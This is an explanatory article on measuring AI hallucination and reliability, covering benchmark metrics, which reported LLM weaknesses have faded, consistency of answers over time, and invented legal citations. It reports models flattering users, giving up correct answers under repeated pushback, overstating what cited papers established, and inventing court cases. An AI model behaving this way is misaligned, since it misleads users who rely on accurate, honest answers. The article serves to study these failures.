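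About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading a picture, although only 58% of the prompts contained one. The most common were mistakes about a position, direction or path, followed by miscounting. Many were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. A confident but wrong count of objects in a picture is a hallucination in the strict sense, though a much less dramatic one than describing a fork that isn't there. In another 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one it received, such as by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. Claude assigned these causes, and Gemini 4 Carbon, as a second judge, chose the same one in 84% of cases.

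More reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following prompts, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Extra reasoning can catch a calculation error, but it can't do much if the model has misread the picture.

The test provides little evidence about whether models flag their errors. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the models hedged correct answers, so we can't tell from these figures whether the hedging is useful. The test also scores a refusal as a failure, which is reasonable for counting coffee mugs, but a test of obscure facts has to distinguish refusals from wrong answers.

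### Three scores from one set of answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built such a benchmark in November 2025. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) asked 6,000 difficult questions about business, law, health, software and other fields. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the revised version of October 2026, reports three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
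- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, which includes wrong answers, partly right answers and abstentions.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It ranges from −100 to 100.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, leads on accuracy with 79% and on net score with 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly (79 − 12 = 67). It failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. (Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.) About one in eight of its answers is false. The hallucination rate is much higher because it leaves out the questions the model answered correctly.

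Gemini 4 Carbon, at a medium setting, has one of the two lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, but its accuracy must be well below Claude's. Claude Fable 5.2, at different settings, has the three highest net scores (67, 65 and 64), so Gemini's net score can be at most 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, that limits its accuracy to about 66%. It therefore failed to answer at least a third of the questions correctly, but it gave wrong answers to only 1% to 4% of all the questions.

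The rankings differ because the hallucination rate leaves right answers out of its denominator. The next table compares Claude with three invented models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Before learning more facts | 50% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 30 |
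| After learning more facts | 65% | 20% | 15% | 57% | 45 |

A model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of 0%, so frequent abstention may be why a small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%. In the last two rows, a model learns the answers to 15% of the questions, all of which it used to decline. It makes no additional errors, but its hallucination rate rises from 40% to 57% because the denominator includes fewer abstentions.

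The hallucination rate is still useful because it shows how a model behaves when it lacks an answer, and Gemini is much more cautious than Claude in those cases. Which model is better depends on how serious an error is. The net score subtracts one point for each error, the same penalty as a 50% confidence threshold. If each error instead loses three points, Claude scores 43, and Gemini would score higher if its accuracy were above about 49%.

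Scores from before October 2026 are not comparable with these, because the revision removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores without any change in the models. In the original test, Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first with a net score only slightly above zero, and all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The leading score is now 67 on a harder set of questions, so models have improved, but the difference between the two scores does not measure by how much.

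### Which weaknesses have faded

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) looked at progress more broadly by repeating the original tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding "expired" if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by September 2026.

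| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, giving up a right answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Inventing software packages, hallucinating in specialised fields |
| Persisted | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Judges preferring their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

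In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, though some other models still did. Part of the improvement on such well-known faults could come from developers training against the published examples, so a model may do worse on a new test of the same weakness.

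A citation to a real paper can still be misleading. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested whether models could tell that 40 research questions from newly accepted papers had not been studied before. When asked only for a judgement, GPT-6 Astra correctly classified 98% as unstudied. In ordinary answers, it stated this plainly for only 8%, and the models tended to overstate what related papers had established. All six leading systems had a gap of 30 to 90 percentage points between their judgements and their ordinary answers, and across 22 models the more capable ones tended to have larger gaps. Astra's figure rose from 8% to 95% when Zyskind assembled the answer from the model's own judgement and separate checks of the cited papers. As in the experiment with pairs of scientists, the model had the information, but its usual way of writing an answer left it out.

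Press coverage emphasised flattery. Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), published by TechInsider in November 2026, takes its headline from one of the three strengthened findings. Queen and Zou's results are more mixed, since six of their 11 findings about sycophancy and deception had expired. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time, although every model gave users more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Flattery is therefore widespread, but the evidence that it has increased overall is weak.

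Error rates can also be out of date by the time they are published. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined more than 1,800 published comparisons of language models and found that the median model was 15.6 months old when the results came out. According to Gubailovsky, the weaknesses that expired in the Stanford study took about 16 months on average. A newly published figure may therefore describe a fault that current models no longer have, but more than half of the 50 findings had not expired.

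### Answers that change

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests chatbots' consistency by asking them the same questions every day. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers the first ten weeks. Several leading chatbots repeatedly answered 22 questions, some simple and some about contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's staff scored the answers for factual accuracy, up-to-date information, balance, openness about sources and uncertainty, and consistency over time and between different wordings.

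Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind some of the more sensitive questions. The most common faults were less obvious, such as presenting old figures or policies as current, or giving a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Answers were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. With 22 questions, the study can show that answers change from day to day, but not how often they do so in general use. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a change came from random sampling, new search results or an update by the company.

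In a separate analysis in August, Full Fact (2026) tested chatbots on fake images and false claims circulating online. Several chatbots gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had published articles about the claims, so having a correction on the web was evidently not enough to prevent it.

Models may also change their answers within a conversation if the user objects. Queen and Zou classed this weakness as expired, but models still give in to longer pressure. In *SPINE* (2026), models first gave the correct position and then faced repeated objections, and every model tested abandoned that position more often as the number of turns grew. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports a similar result from research backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which 15 models gave up accurate answers about the climate after users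 pushed back. These results are compatible with Queen and Zou's if newer models can withstand one objection but not a long argument. Long arguments are the more worrying case for someone who uses a chatbot to test a mistaken belief, because that person is likely to keep objecting.

Users seem to notice problems with how answers are presented. For *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, 193 people wrote prompts intended to provoke hallucinations and then rated the answers on a scale from −1 to 1. On average, they rated factual accuracy 0.34, the traceability of sources 0.18, and honesty of presentation only 0.09. Nobody checked the answers themselves, so the ratings show how reliable the chatbots seemed, and people may trust a false answer more than a true one if it is better presented.

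### Invented cases in court

Some of the clearest evidence of harm comes from court filings. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since kept a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, which listed several hundred by the end of 2025. Such filings waste the time of judges and opponents, and they can damage the case of a client who never used a chatbot.

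The database shows that these errors get past people whose job includes checking sources, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI. The number of cases can rise just because more people use the tools. If people used AI for 100,000 filings in one year, and judges found an invented case in one out of every 500, the database would gain 200 entries. If they used it for a million filings the next year and the rate fell to one in 2,500, the database would gain 400 entries, even though the error rate had dropped by 80%.

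The count also leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer removed before filing. It can grow when judges check citations more carefully. Each entry reflects both a model's error and a person's failure to check the output before submitting it, so better models and more careful lawyers would both reduce the number. Checking every citation in a random sample of filings would give a proper rate of invented citations, but researchers would still have to find out which filings involved AI and which model had produced them.
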